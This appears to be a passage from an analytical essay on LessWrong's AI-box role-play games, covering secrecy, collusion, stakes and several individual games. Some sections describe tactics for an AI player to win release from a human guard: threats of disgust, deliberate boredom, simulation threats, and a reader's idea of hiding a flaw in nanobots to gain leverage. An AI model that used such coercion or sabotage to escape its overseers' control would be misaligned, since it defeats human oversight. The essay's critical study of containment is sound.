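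The secrecy rule is also less strict than many players assume, because the players can publish if both agree. pinkgothic had believed that Yudkowsky would oppose releasing the account, but wrote to him and found that this was a misreading. When readers pointed out that datawitch and Ra could also waive the rule, datawitch said they had kept it because it was the default, but now had a better reason. datawitch had said many things during the game that they would not want on LessWrong, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

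Another reader described how this might happen. If both players know that the log will go online, the AI party may hold back tactics that would embarrass either of them, and the Gatekeeper has a strong new reason to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the person who gave in. Changing names would not help much, since the effective arguments may depend on private details. pinkgothic and Tarwedge partly avoided the problem because they played expecting the log to stay private and only later decided to publish it. This preserves the conditions of a private game, but it works only for players who are happy afterwards with what they said, so the most painful games will still be missing.

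Secrecy is useful to players who intend to play again. Tuxedage had revealed his general approach in earlier reports, though not his arguments. His anonymous opponent in September 2013 used those reports to recognise what he was doing, and both players thought Tuxedage might have won otherwise. This gives active players a good reason to hide their tactics, but it hardly applies to those who have retired from the game. Some readers suspected less respectable motives. One thought AI parties were embarrassed by how weak their arguments looked afterwards, and another thought secrecy made Yudkowsky seem like a mysterious magician. pinkgothic did not feel proud of the win and thought the arguments had come out badly, but published anyway.

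### Bribery, collusion and publicity

A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* pointed out that players could lie about a release. The Gatekeeper might agree to report one falsely in return for money, or because a frightening result would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. A release might also be genuine but have a cause that would not exist with a real AI. A Gatekeeper might take a small bribe when the only consequence is that people hear of an AI win, but would never do so if it meant releasing a dangerous machine.

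Publicity is a more plausible motive for a false report than bribery, because many players already believe that AI is dangerous and would lose little by making one. A Gatekeeper can also genuinely release the AI for publicity, if the AI party appeals to that motive during the game. According to *AI-box experiment*, this appeal can persuade even a Gatekeeper who has dropped out of character, but only one who thinks the publicity would do good.

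Some evidence counts against collusion. The Gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the games for large sums later asked why, if the wins were staged, Yudkowsky then played and lost two more such games. If he knew he had never really won, he would have had little reason to expect to win those. The same Gatekeeper still favoured boxing an AI where it made sense, which would be odd for someone who had lied to discredit boxing. This Gatekeeper would have been involved in any collusion, but the argument about the two losses does not depend on the Gatekeeper's honesty.

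Other people's wins weaken the hypothesis further. In the comments on Tuxedage's report, Roxolan argued that the hypothesis now required a conspiracy of people willing to lie a lot. chaosmage replied that no conspiracy was necessary if SoundLogic was a bad Gatekeeper. Different wins can have different explanations, but this one fits poorly with SoundLogic's earlier record, and a sceptic would need another explanation for each of the other wins.

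Tuxedage tried to rule out collusion. He chose an opponent he did not know, and they donated the winnings to MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so that he could not secretly hand the money back. The donation makes a secret refund less likely, but it is a poor safeguard against a Gatekeeper losing on purpose to spread concern about AI, because such a person would have been glad to see MIRI get the money. Donating to a charity that neither player cared about would have addressed both suspicions.

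The strongest evidence comes from pinkgothic's game, because most of the log is public and readers can check it for a bribe or an appeal to publicity. pinkgothic did not feel part of the LessWrong community and played mainly for fun, and so had little reason to promote its concerns. Tarwedge had thought the AI had no chance of winning and meant to keep it in by any means. The log cannot rule out an agreement made elsewhere, and the players had to reconstruct one stretch of it from memory. To dismiss the result, though, a sceptic has to suppose that two people acted out more than two hours of conversation for no obvious gain.

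### Letting someone else read the log

Some players let a third person read a log that they would not publish. MixedNuts read the log of the game between Tuxedage and SoundLogic, and Alexei read the log of Tuxedage's game against the anonymous Gatekeeper. Both readers confirmed the result and found no breach of the rules. DaemonicSigil's game against Double had a witness.

In pinkgothic's case the reader was a colleague, Alexandra Surdina, who judged the win legitimate but raised a concern the players had missed. They had agreed beforehand that the AI's engineers were competent, which might have made Tarwedge trust the AI more than the rules were meant to allow. Surdina did not think this had decided the game, but she and pinkgothic concluded that the rules should supply a neutral backstory.

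These checks depend on the reader's independence. MixedNuts and Alexei were both former opponents of Tuxedage and belonged to the same small community, so if the players had colluded, the reader could have been involved too. A reader can rule out an open bribe, a trick that fails to meet the definition of release, or an argument in the chat about publicity, but can't detect a bribe made by telephone or a Gatekeeper's private wish to spread the word about AI.

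A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* proposed a more structured version. With both players' permission, a trusted reader would publish only a few facts about the log. For example, the reader would say whether it was true, false or somewhere in between that the AI party won with a real-world bribe, or that the Gatekeeper gave in to promote AI safety. This would tell the public whether the most damaging explanations applied, without exposing anyone's embarrassing conversation. datawitch answered one such question directly, confirming that Ra had not used the threat of disgust. But each answer slightly narrows the range of tactics that later opponents have to consider, so an AI party who plans further games may still refuse.

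Comparing several logs would be more informative. After the SoundLogic game, PrometheanFaun hoped that a group of capable judges would read all the logs and report on them together. The group could see whether AI parties used similar methods and whether Gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would also apply to a real guard. SoundLogic would have considered showing his log to one reader for $1,000 and a promise of secrecy, if Tuxedage agreed.

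### Money at stake

Low stakes offer a simpler explanation for the AI wins, one that doesn't assume dishonesty. A reader of Tuxedage's reports noticed that the AI party rarely wins when the Gatekeeper stands to lose a substantial amount. In the six games with small or no stakes whose terms are known, including Yudkowsky's first two, the AI party won five. In the five games for large sums, three of Yudkowsky's and two of Tuxedage's, it won one. If the stakes made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 7% of the time. That is suggestive, but the figure looks more impressive than it is because the test was done after readers had noticed the pattern.

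The one exception fits the pattern, since the Gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky had decided in advance not to care about the money. This Gatekeeper would have bet against Yudkowsky in almost any other high-stakes game, even against people who only wanted to boast of a win, but not if the Gatekeepers had already put their money in escrow, presumably because they would no longer think of it as theirs to save. According to *AI-box experiment*, Yudkowsky first made sure that his opponents could afford to lose, so even $5,000 may have mattered less to them than one might expect.

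Money probably affects Gatekeepers' preparation as well as their resolve. Alexei told Tuxedage that once his money was at stake, he thought much more seriously about how the AI might win and how to defend himself. But Tuxedage had chosen his opponents by accepting the highest bids, which may have selected the most determined Gatekeepers. It is therefore unclear whether his two losses were due to the high stakes or to the strength of the opponents he selected.

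If Tuxedage had won either of those games, the $750 would have gone to MIRI. A reader remarked that anyone who already gave to MIRI could effectively play for free by using money they would have donated anyway. After the two defeats, Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000 per game, plus another $3,000 if he won, hoping nobody would pay. He then won again, against another anonymous Gatekeeper. If that person paid the full price, the game would be the best counterexample to the idea that having money at stake protects Gatekeepers, but he didn't state the stakes in his brief announcement.

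Players disagree about whether stakes make the game more realistic. When the Gatekeeper who had released Yudkowsky admitted not caring about the money, a reader objected that the player should have acted like the fictional guard, who faced the highest stakes imaginable. Another answered that the guard might honestly conclude that releasing the AI was best, while a player with money at risk would refuse even then. On this view, the game is most realistic without stakes, as long as the player can take the fiction seriously. The argument is right about the guard's reasoning, but it relies heavily on the player's imagination. In the comments on datawitch's report, the commenter who had beaten a friend expected to hold out much longer against a real threat to the world than for $25 and some online reputation. This commenter could also think of at least three tactics within the rules that would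 make losing seem better than enduring two more hours of play.

Another commenter there compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and hardly ever persuade one to let them out. A hospital worker replied with examples of prisoners who had escaped, but they had slipped away from an escort or broken out rather than persuading a guard. The comparison supports the view that strong personal motives help a guard refuse, since a guard who frees an inmate risks losing their job and facing a criminal charge. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can argue better than any prisoner.

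### The offers of 2024

datawitch's report prompted several readers to offer money on their ability to hold out. Two offered $50. Another proposed odds of 10 to 1, with at least $10,000 of the Gatekeeper's money against $1,000 of the AI party's, up to a maximum of $100,000 against $10,000. A mutually acceptable member of the LessWrong community would act as referee. A second reader offered $10,000 against $1,000, and a third was willing to make a similar bet.

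An AI party who accepted the smallest of the 10-to-1 bets would break even with a one-in-eleven chance of winning, or about 9%. At the 33% win rate in the table, the expected profit would be about $2,670. But nobody in the discussion had accepted by May 2024, as the first of these bettors had predicted. One reader thought a winning strategy would resemble an investment pitch, because that is what usually persuades people to hand over that much money, but expected to lose and did not want to play. Another had thought of many ways to manipulate people but decided that none was likely to work that well.

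The lack of takers suggests that these readers did not think the reported win rate applied to a Gatekeeper with $10,000 at risk. It is weaker evidence that no human could win such a game. A player with a 20% chance of winning would lose $1,000 four times out of five, after hours of preparation for a role that Tuxedage and pinkgothic both found exhausting. Because giving in would lose the Gatekeeper so much money, a loss for the AI party would also show little about how the same Gatekeeper would do in a game with no money at stake.

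## Accounts by players who kept the log private

The readers who offered those bets were about as confident as datawitch had been before the game. When Ra suggested playing, datawitch dismissed the idea, seeing no point in spending two hours on a game that seemed impossible for the Gatekeeper to lose. It took datawitch a few minutes to see that Ra really expected to win. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch recalls being unable to imagine losing to anyone of roughly equal ability.

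datawitch had no such confidence about machines, and already believed that a superintelligent AI could get out. Yudkowsky's first opponents, by contrast, were advocates of boxing. datawitch's loss therefore says little about whether the game can change an advocate's mind. It does count against a claim that many readers make about themselves, that somebody who knows the rules and intends to refuse cannot lose to another human being.

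### The plan and the four hours

datawitch barely prepared, but spent some of the day before the game guessing what Ra might try. It could be a clever argument, a lie about some urgent event in the real world, or an appeal to conscience. None of these seemed dangerous to a Gatekeeper who kept calm. In *All of datawitch's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects their remarks on LessWrong, datawitch explained that the main strategy was to break character. A Gatekeeper could also admit that the AI was right and then "stubbornly refuse to let it out anyway". On paper this defence has no gap, because the rules never require a reason for refusing. Ra's confidence still made datawitch nervous in the minutes before the start, since it suggested that Ra knew something datawitch didn't.

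datawitch sent the first message and started a two-hour timer. About four hours later, datawitch typed the words of release, pushed the keyboard aside and lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door. Part of datawitch still could not believe it when writing the account.

The commenter Jiro thought the plan was weak, because admitting that the AI is right "sounds like 'let the salesman get the foot in the door'". Jiro might admit to seeing no holes in an argument, but would put that down to being a flawed human and would not conclude that the argument was correct. This is safer because a Gatekeeper who has called the AI right must act against their own stated judgement for the rest of the game, while one who has only failed to find the mistake can refuse without inconsistency. Nobody outside the game knows whether datawitch ever made such a concession to Ra.

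It is less clear why datawitch did not break character. One reader offered a possible explanation by describing how to beat a player like themselves. The AI party would first get the Gatekeeper so absorbed in the fiction that they made decisions as the guard, not as a player trying to win, and would then appeal to their moral sense. This reader could have resisted by acting like an idiot for two hours, but saw no point in it. Another replied that a Gatekeeper who chooses not to use a legal tactic they think would work is arguably not playing in good faith and should at least tell the public. datawitch answered that breaking character had been allowed and had been the plan. Absorption would explain how a player could abandon such a plan without deciding to, but this is the first reader's guess, and datawitch has not confirmed it.

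### Departures from the standard rules

datawitch listed three departures and thought that none of them had made a difference. The players used Discord, a newer chat program, instead of the IRC channel that the rules recommend. This hardly matters, because they sat in separate rooms and communicated only by text.

They also played for no money. The usual $20 was too little to matter to datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and Ra could not afford a sum large enough to matter. A reader pointed out that they could have reversed the payment, so that the Gatekeeper paid for releasing the AI, and raised the amount until it mattered. If the players were too friendly to care about money passing between them, the loser could pay a charity that neither wanted to support. datawitch's assurance that both took the game seriously is believable, but AI parties have a poor record in games for large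 sums, so money might have made a difference.

The players did not announce the game on LessWrong either, but they agreed before playing that datawitch would write about it. This makes the report more useful than most, because if they would have kept to the agreement after a Gatekeeper win, the game did not become public just because its result was surprising.

datawitch did not count living with Ra as a departure, and the rules do not require the players to be strangers. It may still have mattered more than anything on the list.

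### What datawitch disclosed about the tactic

Both players followed the secrecy rule, but datawitch answered a few questions. A reader asked whether the same technique would work in a second game, with full knowledge of the first and time to plan. datawitch said it would, and would probably take less time. This is surprising, because one of Tuxedage's opponents had held out partly by recognising tactics from his earlier reports. If datawitch is right, Ra's approach did not depend much on surprise.

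Someone then asked whether the weakness Ra had exploited was universal or at least common. The reply in the thread was just "Yes", which doesn't make clear which of the two was meant. It is probably datawitch's, though it does not appear in their collected comments. datawitch had little basis for the claim, because one game can reveal a weakness in one person but not how many others share it. Even the claim about a rematch was a prediction of datawitch's own behaviour, and they had just been wrong in predicting that they were certain to win.

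datawitch ruled out only one tactic, disgust, which was very probably the threat described in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*. Another reader asked whether the AI could claim that the Gatekeeper might be in a simulation where those who refused to release it would suffer terribly. datawitch considered this fair under the rules but did not say whether Ra had made this claim.

Ra did not explain in the thread why the log was kept private. The Gatekeeper, datawitch, was reluctant to see their own words on LessWrong, so they evidently talked about more than the design of the AI, and some of it may have been personal. A commenter on the game of bureaucratic delay, described below, had predicted that a Gatekeeper who started revealing personal details "wouldn't last very long". datawitch's game fits that prediction, but the disclosures may have just come up in a long conversation with a friend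 and had nothing to do with the release.

### The game of bureaucratic delay

*I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that its writer, playing the AI, lost to an anonymous Gatekeeper. The player's name and the exact date are uncertain. The player treats Tuxedage as a standard that beginners need not meet, and a commenter writes of repeating his feats, which suggests a date after his first win as the AI party in September 2013. The site stamped the post 7:30 PM when it was 2:30 PM on the American east coast, and a reader recalled that the site used Universal Time. A five-hour gap occurs only in winter, so the game probably took place between November and March, in the winter of 2013–14 at the earliest.

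The AI party had put off playing for three years because they had no plan for a great game, and finally decided that a mediocre one was better than none. The game felt to them like dealing with a government office. When the AI suggested something, the Gatekeeper would reply that the law did not allow anyone to test it, or would go to check with a colleague and return with a request for clarification. The AI party estimated that everything took three times as long as it should have, which would mean that the 2 hours and 20 minutes of play contained only about 47 minutes of ordinary progress. They were constantly surprised at how much time had passed, and admitted that the Gatekeeper's strategy was a good one.

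It was also mostly within the standard rules, which let a Gatekeeper quote advice from imaginary people such as the colleagues. The claim that the law forbade a test is more doubtful, because the AI party is supposed to supply the facts of the story. But the Gatekeeper settles disputes, and could have declined the test without giving a reason. The AI party could have shortened the waiting, since the rules allow it to announce that a week has passed or that the colleague has approved the request. The account does not mention any attempt to do this. A more experienced player might have lost much less time.

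The AI party caused some of the delay itself. One of its proposals was for nanobots, microscopic robots that the AI designed and the Gatekeeper's engineers checked. Each had a GPS connection and received current information from the CDC, the American public health agency. The AI party said details like these took up "tons of time". They made the proposal more convincing to the engineers in the story but did not help the AI get released, because approving a nanobot could not count as releasing the AI.

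By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of the top 500 hospitals in the United States, round-the-clock video from people's mobile phones, and nanobots loose in the atmosphere. The AI party knew that this would amount to being out of the box in real life but didn't count under the rules. The Gatekeeper's procedures had protected only the decision to release the AI, and under them the Gatekeeper had approved almost everything that would matter outside the game.

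A reader proposed a way to turn these gains into a win. The AI could hide a small flaw in the nanobots, such as one that killed a bacterium an ecosystem depends on. Once the nanobots were in the air, the AI would tell the Gatekeeper that it alone could stop them. Humanity would then face certain death if the AI stayed in the box and only possible death if it got out. The reader thought even a friendly AI might do this, if being free sooner would let it do enough good to outweigh the risk that people would refuse and die.

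This would be a threat inside the story, which the rules permit. One objection was that it would work on only a tiny fraction of Gatekeepers. Another was that engineers have good tools for analysing programs and blueprints, and would become suspicious of a design more complicated than its purpose required. That argument is reasonable for a real laboratory but weaker in the game, where the AI party reports what the engineers find. A simpler weakness is that the Gatekeeper knows no bacteria are dying and can refuse.

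Other readers liked the bureaucracy because they wanted something similar for a real AI. One would have let only a small, carefully vetted group talk to it, in short sessions, and would have barred direct contact with anyone who had the means to free it. Another would have answered most of its arguments by thinking overnight and consulting other intelligent people, and complained that the game does not allow this. The anonymous Gatekeeper came close by consulting imaginary colleagues within the fiction. This used up time but could not provide the main benefit of consultation, which is that other people may notice what the guard has missed. That may be why the nanobots got through.

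No report of the beginner's second game is known, and none appears in GreaterWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, which lists LessWrong's posts on boxing. The list also omits both games in this section, so the second game may still have taken place.

### Acquaintance, time and pace

The two games had opposite results and differed in nearly every way that might matter. Ra lived with the Gatekeeper, datawitch, and knew them well. datawitch acknowledged this advantage but thought a real AI would have it too if it could read the chat logs in which datawitch had confided in friends. That may be true, but a well-designed box would keep such logs from the AI. The beginner played against someone anonymous, and nothing in the account suggests that the Gatekeeper revealed anything personal. Friendship could also have made losing easier to accept for datawitch, who ended the evening impressed by Ra and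 glad to have Ra as an ally.

datawitch's game ran to about twice the agreed two hours. In the comments, datawitch agreed that playing on is a strategic mistake for a Gatekeeper who wants to win, but added that whether the Gatekeeper still wants to by then is "kind of the entire point of a persuasion game". This implies that Ra won in two steps, first by making datawitch want to continue and then by obtaining the release. The first step may have been decisive, because datawitch could have claimed victory at any moment in the second half. The beginner's game went on for only twenty minutes beyond the two hours that Yudkowsky recommends, and the account does not give the agreed minimum. The Gatekeeper found the game uninteresting, so it would probably have been hard to keep them for two hours more.

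The beginner's opponent set the pace. Tuxedage advised AI parties that speed matters in this game, and had overwhelmed SoundLogic with arguments too fast to weigh. Inventing paperwork is a good defence against rapid arguments because the Gatekeeper appears to engage with every proposal while the clock runs. It would be much less useful against an AI party who could persuade the Gatekeeper to ignore the clock. It is unknown whether Ra or datawitch set the pace in their game. datawitch called it intense and compared it to "a social marathon", which could describe either rapid arguments or a slow and painful conversation.

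A commenter on the beginner's account planned to answer every offer with "That might very well be so, but I won't let you out either way", and expected two boring hours. Datawitch took almost exactly this plan into the game with Ra. The beginner's Gatekeeper never had to rely on refusal alone, because there was always another form to fill in. These two games cannot show whether procedure is a stronger defence than willpower, because the players also differed, and a beginner playing a stranger was probably an easier opponent than Ra.

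### What a player's word can establish

The loser wrote each of these accounts, which makes the results easier to believe. datawitch had to admit to giving in after thinking it impossible, and the beginner had to admit to a frustrating defeat. datawitch may have had a motive to exaggerate, having praised a friend in the account and written that the win lends "some small credibility" to Ra's other ideas. Some caution is therefore warranted about how formidable Ra was, but this motive hardly suggests that datawitch invented the release.

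How far a reader should believe the release depends partly on how likely it seemed beforehand. Let *r* be the chance that an AI party wins such a game, and *f* the chance that players would falsely report a release if none had happened. If players who agree to publish always report a real release, the probability that a reported one is genuine is

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Suppose one pair in a hundred would lie about the result. A reader who thinks AI parties win 10% of such games should then be about 92% sure that the release happened, while a reader who thinks they win 1% should be only about 50% sure. To reach 90%, the second reader would have to believe that only about one pair in a thousand would lie. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people can have the same opinion of datawitch's honesty and still disagree about whether the release happened. A log would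 help the doubtful reader most, because a convincing four-hour conversation is much harder to fake than a sentence announcing the result.

Testimony is much weaker evidence about causes. In a comment on datawitch's account, gjm pointed out that readers who say they would have resisted may be fooling themselves, but may also be right that the Gatekeeper gave in "too easily", for reasons that would not apply to a real AI. Nobody can tell which is true without the log. datawitch's statement that the rule changes made no difference is also weak evidence, because datawitch played only one version of the game.

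The beginner's account gives far more detail about what happened, so readers can judge whether the delays would have frustrated them too. But it is only one side's version, because the Gatekeeper gave no summary. The AI party called the invented laws and colleagues a deliberate strategy to use up time, but the Gatekeeper may just have been playing a cautious official.

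## Partly published games that the Gatekeeper won

In three games that the Gatekeeper won, the players published at least part of what they typed, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the players' accounts. Double, who played the AI, quoted the most important messages from a game against DaemonicSigil. The Gatekeeper who beat polymathwannabe posted the log, and so did gracefu, who beat Khoth in 2014. Double and Khoth both tried to make the game so unpleasant that the person playing the Gatekeeper would want it to end, which is a different tactic from persuading the guard in the story that the AI should go free.

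### Double's threat of disgust

Double read about the game in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 collection of Yudkowsky's essays. Double wanted to win because the challenge was interesting, not to learn anything about AI. The game with DaemonicSigil took place after the book came out and probably no later than 2024, when one of datawitch's readers asked about what seems to be the same tactic.

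Double reasoned that a Gatekeeper can dismiss an argument by remembering that it is only a game, or by thinking illogically, but that nobody can reason away disgust. To see whether anyone had tried using disgust, Double checked the list of strategies in *AI-box experiment*. The list includes flooding the Gatekeeper with information and being so boring that the Gatekeeper might release the AI to get back to real life. Disgust is not on the list. Double took this as a sign that the idea was new, but it was a weak sign because most players keep their tactics secret.

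Double considered several ways to cause disgust through text. One was the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. The AI would tell the Gatekeeper that their teeth were growing sharper and their skin was itching. Another was to type letters such as O and D in patterns that suggested clusters of small holes, which some people find repulsive. But Double is squeamish and would have had to endure the material too. A program that copied text from a revolting website line by line would avoid this. Double then realised that the program was unnecessary, because a warning might be enough if the Gatekeeper believed it.

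Double warned DaemonicSigil that Double had found the most disgusting text on the internet and that a program would send it line by line for two and a half hours. The rules required the Gatekeeper to read all of it and to reply. The program would continue once the Gatekeeper had replied, and would ignore everything except the exact words "I let it out". Double claimed that nobody would be monitoring the program, so arguing or pleading would be pointless. A content warning advised everyone except the Gatekeeper to skip to the result.

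An earlier draft also threatened lasting psychological damage. Double cut this line, unsure whether it broke the rule against real-world threats. Double later regretted the cut, since there was no program and so no real threat, but also saw that such lies are weak because a Gatekeeper who trusts the AI party to obey the rules has little reason to fear a threat to break them.

Double started lying in the post that invited people to play, before there was an opponent. The post said that the method would work on Double even with full knowledge of it, and that it was not quite ready. In fact the method was a bluff that would not work on anyone who knew it was one, and the script was almost finished. The pretended delay was meant to make the program believable, because a sensible person would not write one before finding out whether anybody wanted to play. Double concluded that the game begins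 as soon as the players are in contact, and from then on wrote to DaemonicSigil as tersely as possible. Even "I hope I won't disappoint!" seemed risky, because it might hint that the plan would not last long.

DaemonicSigil answered the warning with "Acknowledged." Double sent another message, calling it the last warning, and that failed too. Double had planned nothing further.

Better wording would probably not have saved the threat. The Gatekeeper could stop the program at any time, and therefore had no reason to give in before the first disgusting line arrived. Suppose that holding out is worth *V* to the Gatekeeper, that reading one line costs *c*, and that the program exists with probability *q*. A Gatekeeper who waits, and releases the AI only if the first line comes, can expect

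(1 − *q*)*V* − *qc*,

while one who gives in at once gets nothing. Waiting is better as long as *q* is below *V*/(*V* + *c*). If winning is worth a hundred times as much as avoiding one disgusting line, the Gatekeeper should wait unless they are more than 99% sure that the program exists. Even a program that nobody could stop would not change this much, because the Gatekeeper could close the chat when the text arrived and lose the game then.

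A commenter on Double's account made the same point informally, writing that most people could resist at least until Double started sending something. The commenter would have lured Double into sending the text to find out whether they could withstand it, and suspected that DaemonicSigil had also treated the threat as a curiosity. A Gatekeeper who is curious in this way has a reason to stay once the first line arrives.

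The calculation assumes that the Gatekeeper weighs the threat calmly. A squeamish person might find the wait itself unbearable, and Double was counting on that. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, because most people do not become sad just by imagining a sad event, and they likewise have to feel disgust before it influences them. The commenter thought that actually sending such text might work on a significant fraction of people, but that it would amount to torture and that the people running a real AI could obviously prevent it.

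Double's later messages made the bluff even weaker. According to the warning, the program would ignore nearly everything and its author would not be watching, but Double kept reacting to what DaemonicSigil wrote. Each minute that passed without disgusting text also made it less likely that any existed.

### Turning a reply into a choice

According to Double, DaemonicSigil could now dismiss anything disgusting as text that Double had made up in advance. To prove that the material came from real sources, Double asked DaemonicSigil to name a kind of disgusting thing. DaemonicSigil laughed and replied, "I don't think I'm obligated to name one though." This was a fair reading of the rules, which require the Gatekeeper to reply but not to do what the AI party asks.

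Double then found a way to turn any reply into a choice. Double announced that the first word of DaemonicSigil's next message would select an option, based on the remainder when its number of letters was divided by five. Zero meant brown, one yellow, two red, three eyes and four brain. If the letters were too many or too unclear to count, the choice was bone. "Acknowledged" has twelve letters, which leaves a remainder of two and selects red, while "Lol" selects eyes. Double later thought a simpler scheme might work better, such as whether the first letter comes before *m*, because a Gatekeeper could ask what a remainder is or refuse to count.

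The method produces a choice, but it is poor proof that the material is real. Double wrote the six options, so six invented texts would have been enough. If DaemonicSigil had been free to name anything, Double would have had to find a text about it on the spot. The method also cannot produce a release, because a Gatekeeper who happens to start with a five-letter word has not decided to let the AI out.

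Double also asked whether DaemonicSigil had ever pitied or cried for a character in a story. Double expected a no and had a joke ready about facing a monster worse than the worst evil robot, but DaemonicSigil said yes. This ruined the joke, but Double could have used the answer, since someone who cries over fictional characters might also pity a fictional AI. However, Double had built the whole plan on the threat, and eventually forfeited, out of ideas and unwilling to send anything disgusting.

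### What the 15% estimate is worth

DaemonicSigil's estimate of 15% was for LessWrong readers; for the general population it was 20%. Double concluded that a player who keeps using even a mediocre strategy will win eventually. At 15% per game, an AI party needs 1/0.15, or about 6.7, games on average to get a first win. The chance of at least one win in seven games is

1 − 0.85⁷ ≈ 0.68.

But Double had already lost the first of the seven games. The chance of winning at least one of the six further games that Double considered playing would have been 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%.

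Both figures assume that the rate is 15%, that Double's opponents are a fair sample of LessWrong readers, and that none of them hears about the bluff beforehand. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the odds. For example, the tactic might work on either 5% or 25% of readers, with both rates equally likely before the first game. The average is still 15%, but the loss to DaemonicSigil makes the lower rate more likely, and the chance of at least one win in the next six games falls to about 51%. The uncertainty is probably larger than in this example, because DaemonicSigil was guessing how other people would respond to a threat that had not worked on DaemonicSigil.

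Double took the first of many people who applied to be the Gatekeeper, and could have improved the odds by choosing more carefully. Afterwards Double invited any applicant who would have lost to say so, and nobody did in the comments. That is only slight evidence against the estimate, since applicants may not have read the account, and those who did may not have wanted to admit it. Double also spoiled the tactic for later games by publishing it.

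Commenters asked what a win would have proved. One pointed out that a real guard could turn away and call for the AI to be shut down, so the tactic depends on the rule that keeps the Gatekeeper reading. Double agreed that the tactic went against the spirit of the game, but said that no rule forbade it and the aim had been to win. Double added that the tactic was an example of "incorrect alignment", in which a machine pursues its stated goal and ignores what its makers wanted. The criticism is sound, because if DaemonicSigil had let the AI out, the game would have shown that somebody would rather lose than spend two and a half hours reading something horrible, which few people would dispute.

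### A Gatekeeper who reported a narrow escape

The Gatekeeper who played against polymathwannabe published the log and claimed to have come pretty close to losing. The game was probably played before September 2015, when pinkgothic published a log of an AI win, because a reader of the polymathwannabe log could not recall any log in which the Gatekeeper had lost. The same discussion mentions several other public logs, most of them described as "pretty boring".

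One reader was not impressed by this log either, and objected that considering a release is very different from nearly granting one. A Gatekeeper who plays seriously has to consider a release, and under the Tuxedage rules cannot avoid considering the AI party's arguments. Russell Wallace made the same distinction about his own win over Yudkowsky.

The reader may still have been wrong about this Gatekeeper. A log contains only what a Gatekeeper typed, and someone can be strongly tempted while typing very little. The Gatekeeper knew more about their own temptation, but people find it difficult to judge how close they came to doing something, and they may exaggerate because a narrow escape makes a better story than an easy win. Alexei's report that he came close to losing to Tuxedage is uncertain for the same reasons. Gatekeepers could make such claims easier to assess by privately noting, every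 15 minutes, how likely they think they are to release the AI before the end. A rise from 1% to 40%, for example, would be much more informative than a statement that the game was close.

Readers also discussed whether published logs would help real guards. One expected that the builders of a boxed AI would first hold practice games, work out how to counter the AI's strategies, and train future guards with the logs. In that case, publishing logs would be useful even though it makes the next AI party's job harder, because the guards of a real AI would have the same knowledge. But a real AI might have read the logs too, and the guards would mainly be studying failed attempts, since winning Gatekeepers publish more readily than winning AI parties. Another reader had already wondered whether an AI party had ever really won, given the lack of published AI wins.

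The Gatekeeper said that the game had at least not been boring and that polymathwannabe had enjoyed it enormously. gracefu did not find the game against Khoth as enjoyable.

### Khoth's use of boredom

gracefu reported the game with Khoth in LessWrong's *Open thread, 30 June 2014- 6 July 2014* (2014). Khoth had already played the AI once and lost, and that game had given Khoth an idea for another attempt. gracefu therefore estimated Khoth's chance of winning at 1%, which was higher than gracefu would have given a random volunteer. When the game was over, gracefu posted the log and drew the lesson that the rules needed updating.

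Khoth tried to bore the Gatekeeper, gracefu, into giving up. gracefu complained that Khoth had "abused the style of the experiment" by ruling out the usual remedies for boredom, such as reading a book or watching anime, which Tuxedage's rules forbid as multitasking. pinkgothic, who read the log in 2015, was impressed that Khoth had resisted the urge to check on gracefu, which suggests that Khoth was silent for much of the time. gracefu got through the game partly by thinking about a mathematical problem, but felt closer to giving up because there was only one problem to think about instead of two.

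This was Khoth's second loss as the AI. Someone later denied anonymously that the tactic had ever won a game. The discussion in *Open thread, 30 June 2014- 6 July 2014* supports that denial, since even a reader who defended the tactic there admitted that it didn't work.

lmm, a reader of pinkgothic's account, called the approach "degenerate", and pinkgothic called it "an interesting brand of cruelty" that could work only out of character. The guard in the story is free to pick up a book, and only the player has to sit in front of an empty chat. pinkgothic still thought the game useful because it suggested that an AI party might win more easily on a technicality than by persuasion. Khoth does not seem to have enjoyed the tactic much, and admitted in the log to feeling "kind of bad about it".

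The reader who defended Khoth argued that real guards would have to cope with boredom too, and that over a long period it might be the biggest threat to their effectiveness. gracefu replied that a real guard would be completely safe from this attack because the guard could sit and read. gracefu was right that boredom alone gives a guard with a book no reason to open the box. But a guard who is reading pays little attention to the machine, and a bored guard may start talking to the AI for company, which would give it more chances to persuade the guard. The defender's point is a reasonable warning about guarding a real AI for months, though a game of a few hours cannot test it.

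Khoth's tactic had an advantage over Double's in that it needed no bluff, because the AI party can easily bore the Gatekeeper without having to be bored too. Its weakness is that the boredom still to come shrinks as the game goes on, while the value of winning stays the same. If boredom has a disutility of *b* per hour for the Gatekeeper, then after *t* hours of a *T*-hour game, the remaining disutility is *b*(*T* − *t*). A Gatekeeper for whom the game was worth playing at the start therefore has even more reason to stay as the game goes on. The tactic can work only if the Gatekeeper underestimated the boredom at first, or if the boredom grows faster than the remaining time shrinks.

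Boredom is probably dangerous because it comes as a surprise. The commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating* who planned to refuse every offer expected to be bored, and had therefore already accepted the boredom. Anyone who has read Khoth's log can also bring more mathematical problems.

### Aiming at the player or at the guard

One participant in the 2014 thread, apparently gracefu, observed that the fiction weakens an emotional attack on the guard. A player may feel some pity for an imaginary prisoner, but less than for a real one. The participant did not think this made the game unfair, because an AI party who wins despite the handicap makes a stronger case. By the same reasoning, a win through boredom or disgust would make a weaker case, because these tactics affect the player directly.

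Another participant suggested a tactic that stays inside the fiction. At a good moment, the AI would tell the Gatekeeper that the Gatekeeper is the one in the box, that the conversation is a moral test, and that anyone who frees the AI will be freed too. The claim could unsettle a player absorbed in the story without causing discomfort to one who is not. It is a weak argument for release, because the testers might equally want to see whether the Gatekeeper can be trusted to keep a dangerous AI locked up.

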